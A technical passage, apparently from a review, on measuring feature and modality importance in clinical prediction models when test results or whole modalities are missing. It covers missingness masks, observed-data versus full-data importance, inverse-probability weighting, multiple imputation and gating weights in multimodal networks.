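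This is a reason to be careful with masks, but not always to remove them. Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, trained models on intensive-care patients admitted on weekdays and applied them to weekend admissions, when staff order tests differently. Their network predicted survival, the timing of the next tests, and which of 21 tests they would include. It did better on weekend admissions than models that ignored the testing process. The results are compatible with those of Rockenschaub and colleagues, because a weekend in the same hospital is a fairly mild change in which doctors still test the sickest patients most, as in the second row of the table.

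Larger changes can come from ordinary management decisions. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025), which covers the prediction of bloodstream infections, gives the example of a hospital that starts requiring nurses to tick a box for every routine check. A missing tick, which might previously have meant that a patient was stable, then means nothing. The model can also change what a missing test means, if doctors begin to order tests in response to its predictions.

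Zhou and colleagues tested how well models that predict death within 48 hours transfer between two hospitals, using about 3,000 patients from each. At the first hospital, the model trained on local patients had an area under the curve of 0.71, and the model trained at the second hospital had 0.59. At the second hospital, the local model had 0.60 and the transferred model had 0.58. The hospitals probably differed in their patients as well as their records, so these figures don't show how much of the loss in accuracy came from missing data. The team's corrections for missing data made the transferred models less accurate.

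### Scoring the value and the mask separately

To measure how much of a test's score comes from its absence, an analyst can train three models: one without the test, one with only its mask, and one with both mask and value. The improvement from the first model to the second comes from the mask, and the improvement from the second to the third comes from the value. Unlike the two leave-out scores, these improvements always add up to the total, even when the value column reveals which results are missing. For the meaningless test, the mask contributes 0.042 and the value contributes 0.

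A quicker check on the value is to shuffle the results only among patients who have one, as in the two-variable example. Shuffling the mask alone is less useful because it produces impossible records, such as a real result marked as missing, and the network may respond to them arbitrarily.

A high score for the mask means that the model depends on testing habits. It doesn't show whether those habits will last, so the analyst would have to ask the people who run the hospital. A high score for the value may not hold for the healthy people who never had the test, because a result that separates the sick from the very sick might be much more or less informative among them.

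Doctors order many tests together, so the masks for those tests, which record whether each was done, are nearly identical. If sodium and potassium are always measured from the same blood sample, each mask duplicates the other and scores zero by itself. The analyst should therefore score the masks of such tests as a group.

A mask records only whether a test took place. Every patient in the 4 am comparison had a white blood cell count, so the mask is 1 for all of them and can't account for the difference in survival. If results vary with the time of day, for instance because inpatients have their blood drawn before dawn, a model without the order times may infer the rough time from the result. The analyst would then have to add the hour of the order and the time since the last test as inputs, and score those separately too.

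## Troponin and heart attacks: three different questions about importance

Whether an importance score should count what a model learns from a missing value depends on the score's purpose. Von Kleist and colleagues illustrate this with troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. A biomedical researcher wants to know how closely troponin is related to heart attacks, regardless of a hospital's testing habits. An engineer building a model for a hospital that will keep testing the same kinds of patients wants to know how much troponin results will help the model. An analyst wants to know how much the predictions would improve if doctors ordered the test more often.

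The researcher needs full-data importance, and the engineer needs observed-data importance. For the analyst, the team propose a new measure, the feature measurement importance gradient. They also cite twelve medical studies that report importance scores without stating any assumption about why values were missing.

### Two definitions

Let x* be a patient's true values, whether or not anyone measured them, let x be the recorded values, with a question mark in each gap, and let r be the mask. Both scores are forms of leave-out importance:

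$$I_j^{\text{full}} = E[L(y, f_{-j}(x^*_{-j}))] - E[L(y, f(x^*))]$$

$$I_j^{\text{obs}} = E[L(y, f_{-j}(x_{-j}, r_{-j}))] - E[L(y, f(x, r))]$$

Here f₋ⱼ is a model that takes neither variable j nor its mask as input. The first line uses models trained on complete data, and the second uses models trained on data with gaps. Full-data importance assumes that every variable is complete, not just the one being scored. It can therefore be lower than observed-data importance, as in the two-variable example, where x₁ was useful only because x₂ had gaps.

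Real testing rates vary a lot with the patient's complaint. *Routine creatine kinase testing does not provide clinical utility* covers 9,951 emergency visits for complaints that can point to heart trouble. Doctors ordered heart markers for more than 97% of patients with cardiac chest pain but for fewer than 40% of those with vertigo.

Suppose a department sees equal numbers of patients with chest pain and vertigo, and tests 97% of those with chest pain and 40% of those with vertigo. Doctors decide whom to test by the complaint alone, which is always recorded. A troponin result lowers the expected loss by 0.10 for a patient with chest pain and by 0.02 for a patient with vertigo. Full-data importance is the average of these two reductions, 0.06. Observed-data importance counts the reduction only for patients who have a result, so it is (0.97 × 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.02)/2, or about 0.053.

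### What the researcher has to assume

The engineer can estimate observed-data importance directly, because the records contain everything in the second formula. The first formula includes x*, which is unknown for untested patients, so the researcher needs three assumptions to estimate the importance it defines.

The first assumption is that a recorded value is the true value and that one patient's gaps don't depend on another patient. A laboratory with too little capacity would break the second part of this assumption, because testing one patient could mean not testing the next. The researcher also has to make an assumption about why values are missing, such as that they are missing completely at random (MCAR) or missing at random (MAR). The last assumption, positivity, is that every kind of patient has some chance of a complete record.

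Inverse-probability weighting shows why positivity matters. It recovers the full population from the complete records:

$$p(x^*, y) = \frac{p(r = \mathbf{1},\, x^*, y)}{P(r = \mathbf{1} \mid x^*, y)}$$

where r = **1** means that no variable is missing. Each complete record counts as many times as needed to stand in for similar patients with gaps. In the example, a tested patient with chest pain counts 1/0.97 = 1.03 times and a tested patient with vertigo 1/0.40 = 2.5 times. The weighted average is the correct 0.06. Without weights, the average over tested patients is 0.077, because most of them have chest pain.

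If doctors never tested patients with vertigo, the denominator would be zero for half the population. The researcher would find an importance of 0.10 and could not correct it from the records alone. They would have to assume that troponin works equally well in both groups.

That assumption can be badly wrong. *Prevalence, Determinants, and Clinical Associations of High-Sensitivity Cardiac Troponin* reports that doctors test more widely in the United States than in the United Kingdom. Of the patients tested, 4.2% in the US and 14.5% in the UK had the most common type of heart attack. Among those who tested positive, the shares were 16.4% and 59.7%. A positive result therefore multiplied the odds of this type of heart attack by about 4.5 in the US and 8.7 in the UK. If US doctors had only added more healthy people, with the same rate of false alarms, the two multipliers would be equal. So how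 informative a result is seems to depend on who gets the test.

Positivity requires some chance that all the variables are present in the same record, so it is harder to satisfy with more variables. In hospital data collected from patients over time, every test would have to be possible at every time point.

One of the team's simulations shows what happens when complete records are very rare. Three variables were recorded 40%, 20% and 10% of the time, completely at random, at each of three time points. The chance of a complete history for the last prediction was about five in ten million, and the test set had 40,000 records. The losses estimated from complete records were far from the true values. In an easier version, the rates were 75%, 50% and 30%, so about 57 test records would have a complete history, and the estimates were acceptable. The team describe the harder case as an effective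 violation of positivity. Every kind of record still had some chance of being complete, but the chance was too small to be useful in a dataset of ordinary size.

### If the hospital stopped testing

Observed-data importance can differ widely from the loss that would result from abandoning a test. It is measured by removing the troponin results from the model's inputs while the hospital continues testing, so the data still include other tests that doctors order because of troponin.

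Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have raised troponin, and only they get an angiogram, an X-ray of the heart's arteries. The angiograms show that 60 of them are having a heart attack. None of the other patients are. A model without troponin still predicts perfectly from the angiograms, so troponin's observed-data importance is zero. If the hospital stopped measuring troponin, there would be no angiograms either. The best prediction would then be a 6% risk for everyone, with a squared error of 0.056.

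Von Kleist and colleagues call this second quantity leave-one-covariate-unmeasured importance. It equals observed-data importance only under restrictive conditions, mainly that measuring one variable doesn't affect whether doctors measure the others. Estimating it is a causal inference problem, which they leave for later work.

### The gain from a few more tests

The analyst's question is about a small change in the other direction. If doctors test a given patient with probability π, the odds of testing are π/(1 − π). Von Kleist and colleagues multiply these odds by a factor δ, which changes the probability to

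$$\pi_\delta = \frac{\delta\pi}{\delta\pi + 1 - \pi}$$

Doubling the odds raises a testing rate of 40% to 57% and a rate of 97% to 98.5%. The measurement gradient is the rate at which the expected loss falls as δ rises from 1, with the model unchanged:

$$G_j = -\frac{d}{d\delta}\,E[L(y, f(x, r))]\,\Big|_{\delta = 1}$$

At δ = 1, the probability of a test grows at the rate π(1 − π), and the probability of no test shrinks at the same rate. Relative to their present size, tested cases therefore gain weight at the rate 1 − π and untested cases lose weight at the rate π. Applying these changes to the loss of every record gives a compact form of the team's result:

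$$G_j = E[L\,(\pi_j - r_j)]$$

To estimate this, the analyst trains a second model to predict whether a patient will get the test, using the information on file before the decision. The gradient is the average of L(π̂ − r) over the records. The team recommends fitting the second model on separate data.

In the emergency department, the gradient is the average of π(1 − π) times the improvement from a result. This average is 0.0029 for chest pain, 0.0048 for vertigo, and 0.0039 overall. Patients with vertigo contribute more, even though the result is less useful for them, because nearly all patients with chest pain already get the test.

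The gradient still depends on completeness. Where the completeness rule holds, observed-data importance is q times full-data importance, and the gradient is qm times full-data importance. A test with 1% completeness has a gradient of about 1% of its full-data importance, because multiplying very small odds adds few tests. An analyst with a fixed budget should divide the gradient by the average of π(1 − π), the rate at which tests are added. In the emergency department, this gives an improvement of 0.029 per extra test, about half the full-data importance of 0.06.

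Unlike full-data importance, the gradient doesn't require positivity. If doctors never test a patient, the odds of testing are zero and stay zero when multiplied. The weights π − r also stay between −1 and 1, whereas inverse-probability weighting would count a patient with a 1% chance of a complete record a hundred times. But the gradient can't be used to predict what would happen if doctors began testing a group they had never tested.

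It also has to assume that the decision to test depends only on information already on file. Suppose doctors order troponin for difficult cases, but nothing in the records shows which cases are difficult. The loss for the tested patients might be 0.20 with the test and 0.30 without it, while the loss for the easy, untested patients is 0.05. The formula compares 0.20 with 0.05 and gives a negative gradient, although the test helps everyone who gets it.

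### How the rankings differed in simulations

The team tested the measures on 100,000 simulated records with three variables at three time points. The outcome was always 1 if a weighted sum of the current and previous values was positive, and 1 with 20% probability otherwise. The model was a convolutional neural network, with zeros filling the gaps in its input. The first row of the table is the simulation from the first section, where more gaps offset larger weights.

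| Simulation | Share recorded: x₁, x₂, x₃ | Full-data importance | Observed-data importance | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights 1:2:3, gaps at random | 75%, 50%, 30% | x₃ highest, x₁ lowest | About equal | – |
| Same weights, gaps in x₁ and x₂ depend on x₃ | About the same | Unchanged | x₃ lower than before | – |
| Equal weights, x₃ constant over time | 100%, 50%, 100% then 50% | Equal by design | x₃ high | x₂ positive, x₁ zero, x₃ slightly negative |

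In the second simulation, earlier values of x₃ affected whether later values of x₁ and x₂ went missing. The masks of x₁ and x₂ therefore carried information about x₃, and the network could recover some of it when x₃ was withheld. Informative gaps usually raise the score of the variable that has them, but here they lowered the score of a different variable. (The paper's list of settings names x₂ as the cause of the gaps. That wouldn't explain the fall in x₃, so it is probably a misprint.)

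The third simulation is the best argument for the gradient. A patient's x₃ never changed, and the first measurement was always on record, so later measurements added nothing. Both leave-out scores were high for x₃ because the network's predictions depended on its value, but only the gradient could show that one measurement was enough. The gradient was slightly negative, which must be due to the trained network or random error, since an ideal predictor can't get worse when it receives a value it already has.

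The team had no real data with known answers. They also note that their confidence intervals may be too narrow because they didn't retrain the network for each resample. The simulations illustrate the definitions well, but they don't show how often the rankings would differ in a real hospital.

### Which method answers which question

Von Kleist and colleagues also sort the usual ways of handling missing data by the question each can answer.

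| Treatment of the gaps | Full-data importance | Observed-data importance |
|---|---|---|
| Average or zero, with a mask | Biased | Correct if the model is flexible enough |
| Tree program that accepts gaps | Not suitable | Correct |
| Value predicted from the other variables, before scoring | Biased | Biased |
| Complete records only | Correct under MCAR | Not suitable |
| Weighted complete records | Correct if the weights are right and positivity holds | Not suitable |
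| Multiple imputation with the outcome | Correct if the imputation model is right | Not suitable |
| Multiple imputation without the outcome | Biased | Not suitable |

Filling gaps with the average suits the engineer, though it has a poor reputation among statisticians. When combined with a mask, the average adds no information about the patient, which matches the conditions in which the model will be used.

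As the first section noted, predicting each missing value from the other variables before scoring suits neither question. It doesn't suit the researcher's question because a single best guess hides the uncertainty. Suppose the risk is high only above a troponin level of 50, and an untested patient's level is equally likely to be 20 or 60. The best guess is 40, which puts the patient in the low-risk group despite a 50% chance that the risk is high. The team show that this substitution is harmless only if the model and the score are both linear, which is rare.

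The engineer's problem is that information can leak between columns. If the analyst has used troponin to fill gaps in another blood marker, that marker's column still contains information from troponin after troponin is withheld. The analyst can avoid this by making the imputation part of the model, so that f₋ⱼ fills its gaps using only the variables available to it. Predicted values can then work very well.

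The significance test *AICO* uses the term "observed-data importance" for something slightly different. It drops the test records in which the tested variable is missing and scores the rest. In the emergency department, averaging over tested patients gives 0.077, whereas von Kleist's definition gives 0.053 because it includes the untested patients. An engineer who wants the benefit per patient seen should multiply the first number by the share tested, 68.5%. (*AICO* reports a median effect, for which this conversion wouldn't be exact.)

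### Why the outcome must enter the imputation model

Multiple imputation fills each gap with a random draw from values plausible for that patient. The analyst repeats this to produce several complete tables, scores the variable in each, and averages the scores. Unlike single best guesses, random draws preserve the spread of the real values.

The draws must also preserve troponin's relation to the outcome. If the imputation model leaves out whether a patient had a heart attack, it draws troponin values for heart-attack patients from the same range as for others with similar records. The imputed values then add nothing to the prediction beyond what the other variables provide, so the analyst has assumed that the missing values were unimportant before measuring their importance. Analysts often leave the outcome out anyway, because a poor imputation model can put too much information about the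 outcome into the imputed values and inflate the importance score.

In *The 'Why' behind including 'Y' in your imputation model*, D'Agostino McGowan, Lotspeich and Hepler (2023) use an example where the outcome is y = 2x + noise, and x is on average 1 higher when a second variable, z, is 1 than when z is 0. x is missing half the time when z is 1 and a quarter of the time when z is 0. The table's last column adds how much a linear model's squared error falls when it can use x, which is the squared covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x.

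| Gaps in x filled with | Variance of x | Covariance with y | Slope | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (No gaps) | 1.25 | 2.50 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Best guess from z | 0.875 | 1.75 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Best guess from z and y | 1.175 | 2.50 | 2.1 | 5.3 |
| Random draw given z | 1.25 | 1.75 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Random draw given z and y | 1.25 | 2.50 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

D'Agostino McGowan and colleagues conclude that the model must include the outcome for random draws and exclude it for single best guesses. This advice is about slopes. A best guess from z gives the correct slope because the variance and covariance shrink by the same factor, but it still understates the importance of x by 30%. Only random draws that use the outcome get both the slope and the importance right. Leaving the outcome out of the draws halves the importance.

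*Addressing Missing Exposures in Causal Inference* (2026) found errors of similar size when estimating the effect of an exposure, such as a treatment, that was missing for some people. Imputing the missing values without using the outcome made the estimates about 46% too small, even though whether a value was missing depended only on other recorded variables. When it also depended on the outcome, the estimates were 68% too small. Including the outcome in the imputation removed nearly all of this bias.

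QRISK, a widely used model of cardiovascular risk, originally gave the cholesterol ratio a coefficient of 0.00 for both sexes, although cholesterol is an established risk factor. As D'Agostino McGowan and colleagues recount, its developers had left the outcome out when imputing missing values. After they included it, the coefficients were 3.22 for women and 3.30 for men. The omission may not have been the only fault, because even filling gaps with random draws unrelated to the patient, as in *ITU-DESC*, shrinks a slope only in proportion to the share of values missing. A coefficient of 0.00 would need almost every value to be missing.

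The engineer can't use this remedy, because nobody knows a new patient's outcome when the model makes its prediction.

### Whether the confidence intervals can be trusted

Imputed values also affect how certain a score appears. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies, and the share that do is its coverage. If the analyst fills the table once and treats the result as real data, the interval ignores the fact that other values were possible. After multiple imputation, Rubin's rule adds this uncertainty back:

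$$V = \bar{W} + \left(1 + \frac{1}{K}\right)B$$

Here K is the number of imputed tables, W̄ is the average variance of the score within a table, and B is the variance of the score between tables. If W̄ is 0.0004, B is 0.0003 and K is 5, the interval is 38% wider than one based on W̄ alone.

In *Confidence Intervals for Random Forest Permutation Importance with Missing Data*, Föge and Pauly (2025) tested this on twelve simulated problems with 20 variables each. They compared three methods of single imputation with multiple imputation using two of those methods, and ran each of 216 conditions 1,000 times. With only 100 records, the confidence intervals for useful variables were unreliable even when no data were missing.

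With 250 or 500 records, the results depended heavily on how much data was missing. Under MAR with 30% missing, only the intervals based on Rubin's rule had coverage of at least 90% for the most important variables. Single imputation with random forests often had coverage below 50% for moderately important variables. Coverage was worse under MCAR, falling close to zero for random-forest imputation at high missing rates, and even multiple imputation was reliable only when 10% of values were missing.

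Coverage was worse under MCAR, which is odd because MCAR is normally the easier case. The deletion procedure may explain this. Under MAR, Föge and Pauly seem to have applied the missing rate only to the half of the records with low values of one chosen variable, so a rate of 50% would have removed only a quarter of the values. They also mention only the other input variables as predictors in the imputation. If they left out the outcome, the scores would have been too low, and widening an interval around the wrong number can only partly make up for that.

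*Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, by Golchian and Wright, compared ways of filling in missing values on simulated datasets of 1,000 records. They trained linear models and XGBoost, retrained each model up to 20 times on resampled data, and calculated intervals for permutation importance and average absolute Shapley values. With 40% of values missing, the share of intervals containing the true value was usually close to the intended 95% under multiple imputation, but well below it under single imputation. Filling gaps with the average performed particularly poorly. For permutation importance in XGBoost, it made the intervals narrower as more values went missing, so an analyst would appear more certain with less data.

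Single imputation with random forests overestimated importance, whereas filling with averages underestimated it. Golchian and Wright suspect this is because the imputation used the outcome as a predictor. In the table above, a best guess that uses the outcome has the same effect on a smaller scale, raising the importance of x from 5.0 to 5.3.

They also deleted 40% of the values from a red wine quality dataset. The prediction error was 0.41 with complete data, 0.42 after multiple imputation and 0.48 after filling gaps with averages. Alcohol was the most important variable in all three cases, but filling gaps with averages made its importance far too low and its interval too narrow.

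Both studies count an interval as correct if it contains the score from complete data, which is the researcher's target, so their results give the engineer no reason to stop using averages with a mask. For the researcher, multiple imputation is clearly better than filling the table once, but its good coverage may be partly luck. Golchian and Wright found that multiple imputation overstated the variance while resampling understated it, and the two errors roughly cancelled out in their simulations. Föge and Pauly had no proof that Rubin's rule is valid for permutation importance, and when they deleted 10% of the values from five real datasets, no imputation method consistently produced the intervals closest to those from complete data.

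## Images and signals that are often absent: importance in multimodal networks

A patient's record can also lack a whole modality, such as a scan, a heart trace or a set of notes. Liang, Pan and Xiong (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from Multimodal Clinical Records under Non-Random Modality Missingness*, found no discharge summary for 24.5% of patients in MIMIC-IV, the successor to the MIMIC-III hospital database.

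Researchers usually test whether a modality is worth having by training one network with it and one without, then comparing the two on held-out patients. The training and held-out patients all have every modality, so the difference in the networks' performance is a leave-out importance computed only from complete records. Those records are rarely representative. For example, women normally have a breast biopsy only after an abnormal mammogram, so patients with both tend to differ from the rest.

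Choi, Jeanselme and colleagues (2026) point out in *ICYM2I* that if the comparison shows a modality is valuable, the hospital will collect it for more patients. The result may not hold for these patients, who may be unlike the ones in the study. The hospital therefore needs to know the modality's full-data importance.

### Two groups of patients, X-rayed at different rates

Suppose a clinic has a heart trace for all 1,000 patients. Half are breathless, and 80% of these get a chest X-ray. The other half came for a check-up, and 10% of these get one. Adding the X-ray to the trace lowers a network's error rate from 30% to 15% for breathless patients and from 10% to 8% for check-up patients.

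The clinic has 400 X-rays of breathless patients and 50 of check-up patients. To estimate what would happen if everyone had an X-ray, the analyst uses inverse-probability weights, as in the troponin example. If the clinic plans a different policy, the weight is the planned X-ray rate divided by the past rate.

| Estimate | Weight: breathless | Weight: check-up | Error with trace | Error with both | Gain (points) |
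|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rayed patients, unweighted | 1 | 1 | 27.8% | 14.2% | 13.6 |
| If everyone gets an X-ray | 1.25 | 10 | 20.0% | 11.5% | 8.5 |
| If 80% and 40% get one | 1 | 4 | 23.3% | 12.7% | 10.7 |

The unweighted estimate understates how useful the trace is and overstates how useful the X-ray is. It still gives the right benefit per X-ray for a clinic that won't change which patients it X-rays. Weighting also makes the average less precise. The 50 check-up patients now carry half the total weight, so the average over the 450 records is about as precise as one over 178 equally weighted records.

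Choi and colleagues apply the weights twice. During training, each patient's loss becomes

$$\ell_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{1}{1 - P(\text{missing} \mid C)}\;\ell$$

where C is the recorded information that determines who has the modality. It can include the other modality. The same weights then go into the evaluation. Weighting only the evaluation would give a fair test of a network that had learned mostly from breathless patients, and weighting only the training would give an unfair test of a better network.

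The method requires positivity and values missing at random, so C has to contain everything that affects both whether a value is missing and the outcome. Choi and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car whose laser sensor fails in extreme weather. The weights can correct for the failures if the car's video shows the weather, but not if the sensor fails because of the temperature, which the camera can't see.

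### Unique, shared and combined information

Choi and colleagues also measure how much a modality reveals about the outcome in bits, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. They split the total for two modalities into four parts:

$$I(Y:(X_1,X_2)) = \text{unique}_1 + \text{unique}_2 + \text{shared} + \text{combined}$$

Shared information is available from either modality, while combined information is available only when both are present. If X₂ is a copy of X₁, all the information they carry about Y is shared. If X₁ and X₂ are random bits and Y is 1 when exactly one of them is 1 (the XOR rule), all the information is combined, because neither bit alone helps predict Y.

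To divide up the total in real data, Choi and colleagues use a rule by Bertschinger and colleagues. It defines the unique information in X₁ as the smallest gain from adding X₁ to X₂ across all hypothetical populations in which each modality alone has the same relation to Y as in the real one. Choi and colleagues use a neural network to search for this minimum, and the weights correct the quantities the network has to match.

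The leave-out importance of X₂ is the gain from adding it to X₁, which equals X₂'s unique information plus the information available only from the two together. Two modalities can therefore both have low leave-out importance because they share much of their information, or because neither contains much.

### When the naive estimate is too high or too low

The first experiment used 10,000 records of two random bits, with an outcome defined by a logical rule. The outcome is 1 under AND if both bits are 1, and under OR if at least one is. Choi and colleagues removed x₂ and the outcome from half of the records, at a rate that depended on x₁. Their results fit a version in which 80% of records with x₁ = 1 kept x₂, compared with 20% of those with x₁ = 0, although the paper's formula has these rates the other way round. The table shows areas under the curve. Every model scored 1.00 when it had both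 bits.

| Records used | AND: x₁ alone | AND: gain from x₂ | OR: x₁ alone | OR: gain from x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Those with x₂, unweighted | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Those with x₂, weighted | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

The same gaps made x₂ look twice as useful as it was under AND and about a third as useful as it was under OR. Under AND, x₂ matters only when x₁ is 1, which is when it was mostly recorded. Under OR, it matters only when x₁ is 0, which is when it was mostly missing. So the naive estimate is too high when a modality is recorded mainly in the cases where it helps most, and too low when it is recorded mainly in the others.

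The information measures changed in the same way. Under AND, the full data gave 0.26 bits of shared information, 0.47 of combined information, and no more than 0.05 unique to either bit. Without weights, the unique information in x₂ rose to 0.44. With weights, it fell back to 0.03. The published table assigns the 0.44 to x₁, but calculating it directly from the probabilities assigns it to x₂, which also fits the areas under the curve. Under XOR, x₂ alone does not help predict the outcome in the full data, but by the same calculation it would predict the outcome correctly in 80% of the incomplete sample.

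Deleting x₂ completely at random left the estimates roughly unchanged, as it should. When the missingness of x₂ depended on unrecorded information, weighting did not help. Under XOR, the estimated area under the curve for x₁ alone was 0.80 with or without weighting, while the true value was 0.51.

The team then simulated larger inputs with known unique and shared parts, and the error was again smallest when they used weights in both training and evaluation. In this simulation they used the true probabilities of missing data, which no analyst would have in practice.

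Two further experiments deleted modalities from real datasets. The first used 10,166 clips from TED talks to predict whether a punchline gets a laugh. The team removed sound and video from 30% to 70% of the clips, and the choice of clips depended on the transcript. The weighted estimates were consistently closer to the full-data values than the unweighted ones, and attributed more unique information to sound and video. When the deletions depended on the sound and video themselves, weighting made little difference. The second experiment used 9,000 memes, some of them hateful, and removed text depending on the image. This barely changed the mix of memes, so the two estimates were similar until 70% of the text was gone, when the weighted one recovered the unique information better.

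### Heart traces and chest X-rays

The clinical test concerned structural heart disease, which doctors usually diagnose with an ultrasound scan of the heart. Choi and colleagues collected records of 98,397 adults who had had both an ultrasound and an electrocardiogram (ECG, a heart trace) within a year. About 21% had the disease. Only 12.8% also had a chest X-ray, and the question was whether X-rays help to detect the disease when an ECG is available. A logistic regression estimated each patient's chance of having an X-ray from the ECG, age and sex. These results come from the paper's 2025 version:

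| Estimate | AUC: ECG | AUC: X-ray | AUC: both | Unique: ECG | Unique: X-ray | Shared | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Weighted | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.01 |

Choi and colleagues report that weighting lowered the X-ray's unique share of the total information from about 5% to 1.8%, so the unweighted estimate was too high. They conclude that X-rays are not independently useful for this diagnosis. That may well be true, but the weighting adds little evidence for it. The X-ray's unique information was 0.01 bits with and without weighting, and its share fell only because the estimate of shared information rose almost fivefold. Even without weighting, adding the X-ray didn't improve the area under the curve.

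The rise in shared information probably comes from the estimation, because the accuracy hardly changed. When 21% of patients have a disease, the uncertainty about who has it is 0.73 bits per patient. The weighted total of 0.57 bits would remove more than three-quarters of that. A model with an area under the curve of 0.83 would remove less than 0.2 bits, close to the unweighted total of 0.22, if its scores were normally distributed in patients with and without the disease. Choi and colleagues warn that their information measure can be numerically unstable.

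It is also unclear whether ECG, age and sex explain who gets an X-ray. A doctor might order one because of a cough or a fever, and a fever may not show up in any of the three. The weights also don't correct for the selection of patients for ultrasound. Everyone in the study had an ultrasound, so the results may not apply to screening people whom no doctor has yet suspected of having heart disease. Unlike the simulations, the study has no known right answer to check the results against.

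When there are more than two modalities, Choi and colleagues suggest comparing each one with all the others combined, because the split into four parts works only for two inputs.

### Whether learned weights follow quality or availability

Many multimodal networks calculate a gate or an attention weight for each modality. These weights respond to individual records, but they are not necessarily a direct measure of importance. *Mitigating Strong-Modality Collapse in Multimodal Learning via Inverted Asymmetric Fusion* (2026) describes a network that classifies humour from text, audio and video. The network gives the audio about 90% of the weight for a plain "Happy Tuesday!" spoken in a warm voice, and deadpan lines also shift weight away from the text. The weights seem to respond to quality, but the evidence comes from selected examples, and the network mislabelled some clips with a high text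 weight.

The weight a network gives an input can also change when an input is missing. *Segregate, Refine, Integrate* (2026) removed the video from every test clip in a Chinese sentiment dataset. The video gates closed and the audio gates opened, mostly in the early layers, although the network had not been explicitly trained to do this. Because every test clip lost its video, the test doesn't show whether gaps in the training data would have lowered the weight of video when it is present.

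Fan, Ou and colleagues (2024), in *MDA*, describe an attention mechanism that gives less weight to a modality when it is irrelevant, noisy or missing. They take the weights to indicate which kind of imaging suits which disease. But a modality's average weight also falls when it is often missing, so the average alone can't show how useful that modality is.

Some designs exclude missing modalities from the weights. In *Latent World Recovery for Multimodal Learning with Missing Modalities* (2026), as in *SimMLM*, the weights of the modalities that are present add up to one. Averaging each modality's weight over the patients who have it doesn't remove the effect of availability. Suppose everyone has a heart trace, one patient in five also has a scan, and the network gives the scan a weight of 0.75 and the trace 0.25 when both are present. When a patient has only a trace, its weight is 1. The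 trace then averages 0.85 among the patients who have it and the scan 0.75, even though the scan gets more weight whenever both are present. The comparison is fair only among patients with the same set of modalities.

*Prospective evaluation of multimodal respiratory failure prediction* (2026) makes that comparison by leaving out patients without a matching chest X-ray, and treats the gate value as the estimated importance of the X-ray. Missing X-rays therefore can't lower the gate value, but it describes only the patients whom doctors chose to X-ray. Choi and colleagues try to correct this selection problem.

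How often a modality is dropped in training is also hard to interpret, because methods raise the rate for different reasons. *ShapKO* (2026) drops a modality more often if its Shapley value is above average, while *Quality-Aware Multimodal Fusion Reveals Implicit Identity in Valence-Arousal Features* (2026) does so if a learned score rates the modality as unreliable.

Gaps in the training data are likely to affect the learned weights. *BALM* (2026) argues that a modality that is often missing contributes less to the gradients, as a zero-filled variable does, so the network learns from it more slowly than from the others.

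Pham, Le and colleagues (2026) provide the closest experimental evidence in *MissBench*. They deleted text, audio and video from four sentiment and emotion datasets, either at equal rates or at unequal ones, such as 40%, 50% and 60%. They then tested the trained models by removing modalities in every combination from complete test data, so differences in contribution had to come from training. Models that seemed robust under equal rates could still rely on the modalities very unevenly under unequal rates.

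In one model tested in *MissBench*, trained with modalities missing at unequal rates, text consistently caused the largest weight updates. Pham and colleagues attribute this to the missing rates, but text may simply have been the most informative modality. *Lluna* (2026), which computes Shapley values for modalities, ranked text first on several similar datasets. The main index in *MissBench* is also easy to misread, because Pham and colleagues describe 1 as perfect balance, but their formula gives 0 for perfect balance and 1 when a single modality contributes everything. The benchmark measures performance drops and gradient sizes, not learned gates.

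Shapley values are an alternative to reading the gates, but they depend on what replaces an absent modality. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* reports its values against two baselines, one that sets every modality to its average and one that draws values from real participants. When averages fill the gaps, a missing modality scores exactly zero against the average baseline, but a nonlinear model can give it a positive or negative score against real participants, as with the mean-filled variables in the California section.

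None of these experiments separates the effect of quality on a learned weight from the effect of availability. A suitable test would use two modalities of equal quality, such as two microphones that record the same speech with equally strong but independent noise. The researcher would randomly delete 80% of one microphone's recordings from the training data, train the network several times, and compare the average gate weights on test clips that have both recordings. The weights should be equal if the gates follow quality, but the microphone with all its recordings should get more weight if they follow availability. The researcher could then add noise to that microphone's recordings until the weights match, which would measure how large a difference in quality offsets the difference in availability.

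A lower weight for the sparse microphone could still describe the network accurately, because the network may have learned to use that microphone badly. As with the spiral network, the researcher could check this by testing each microphone alone. The researcher could also add clips, keeping the missing rate the same, to see whether more examples raise the weight.
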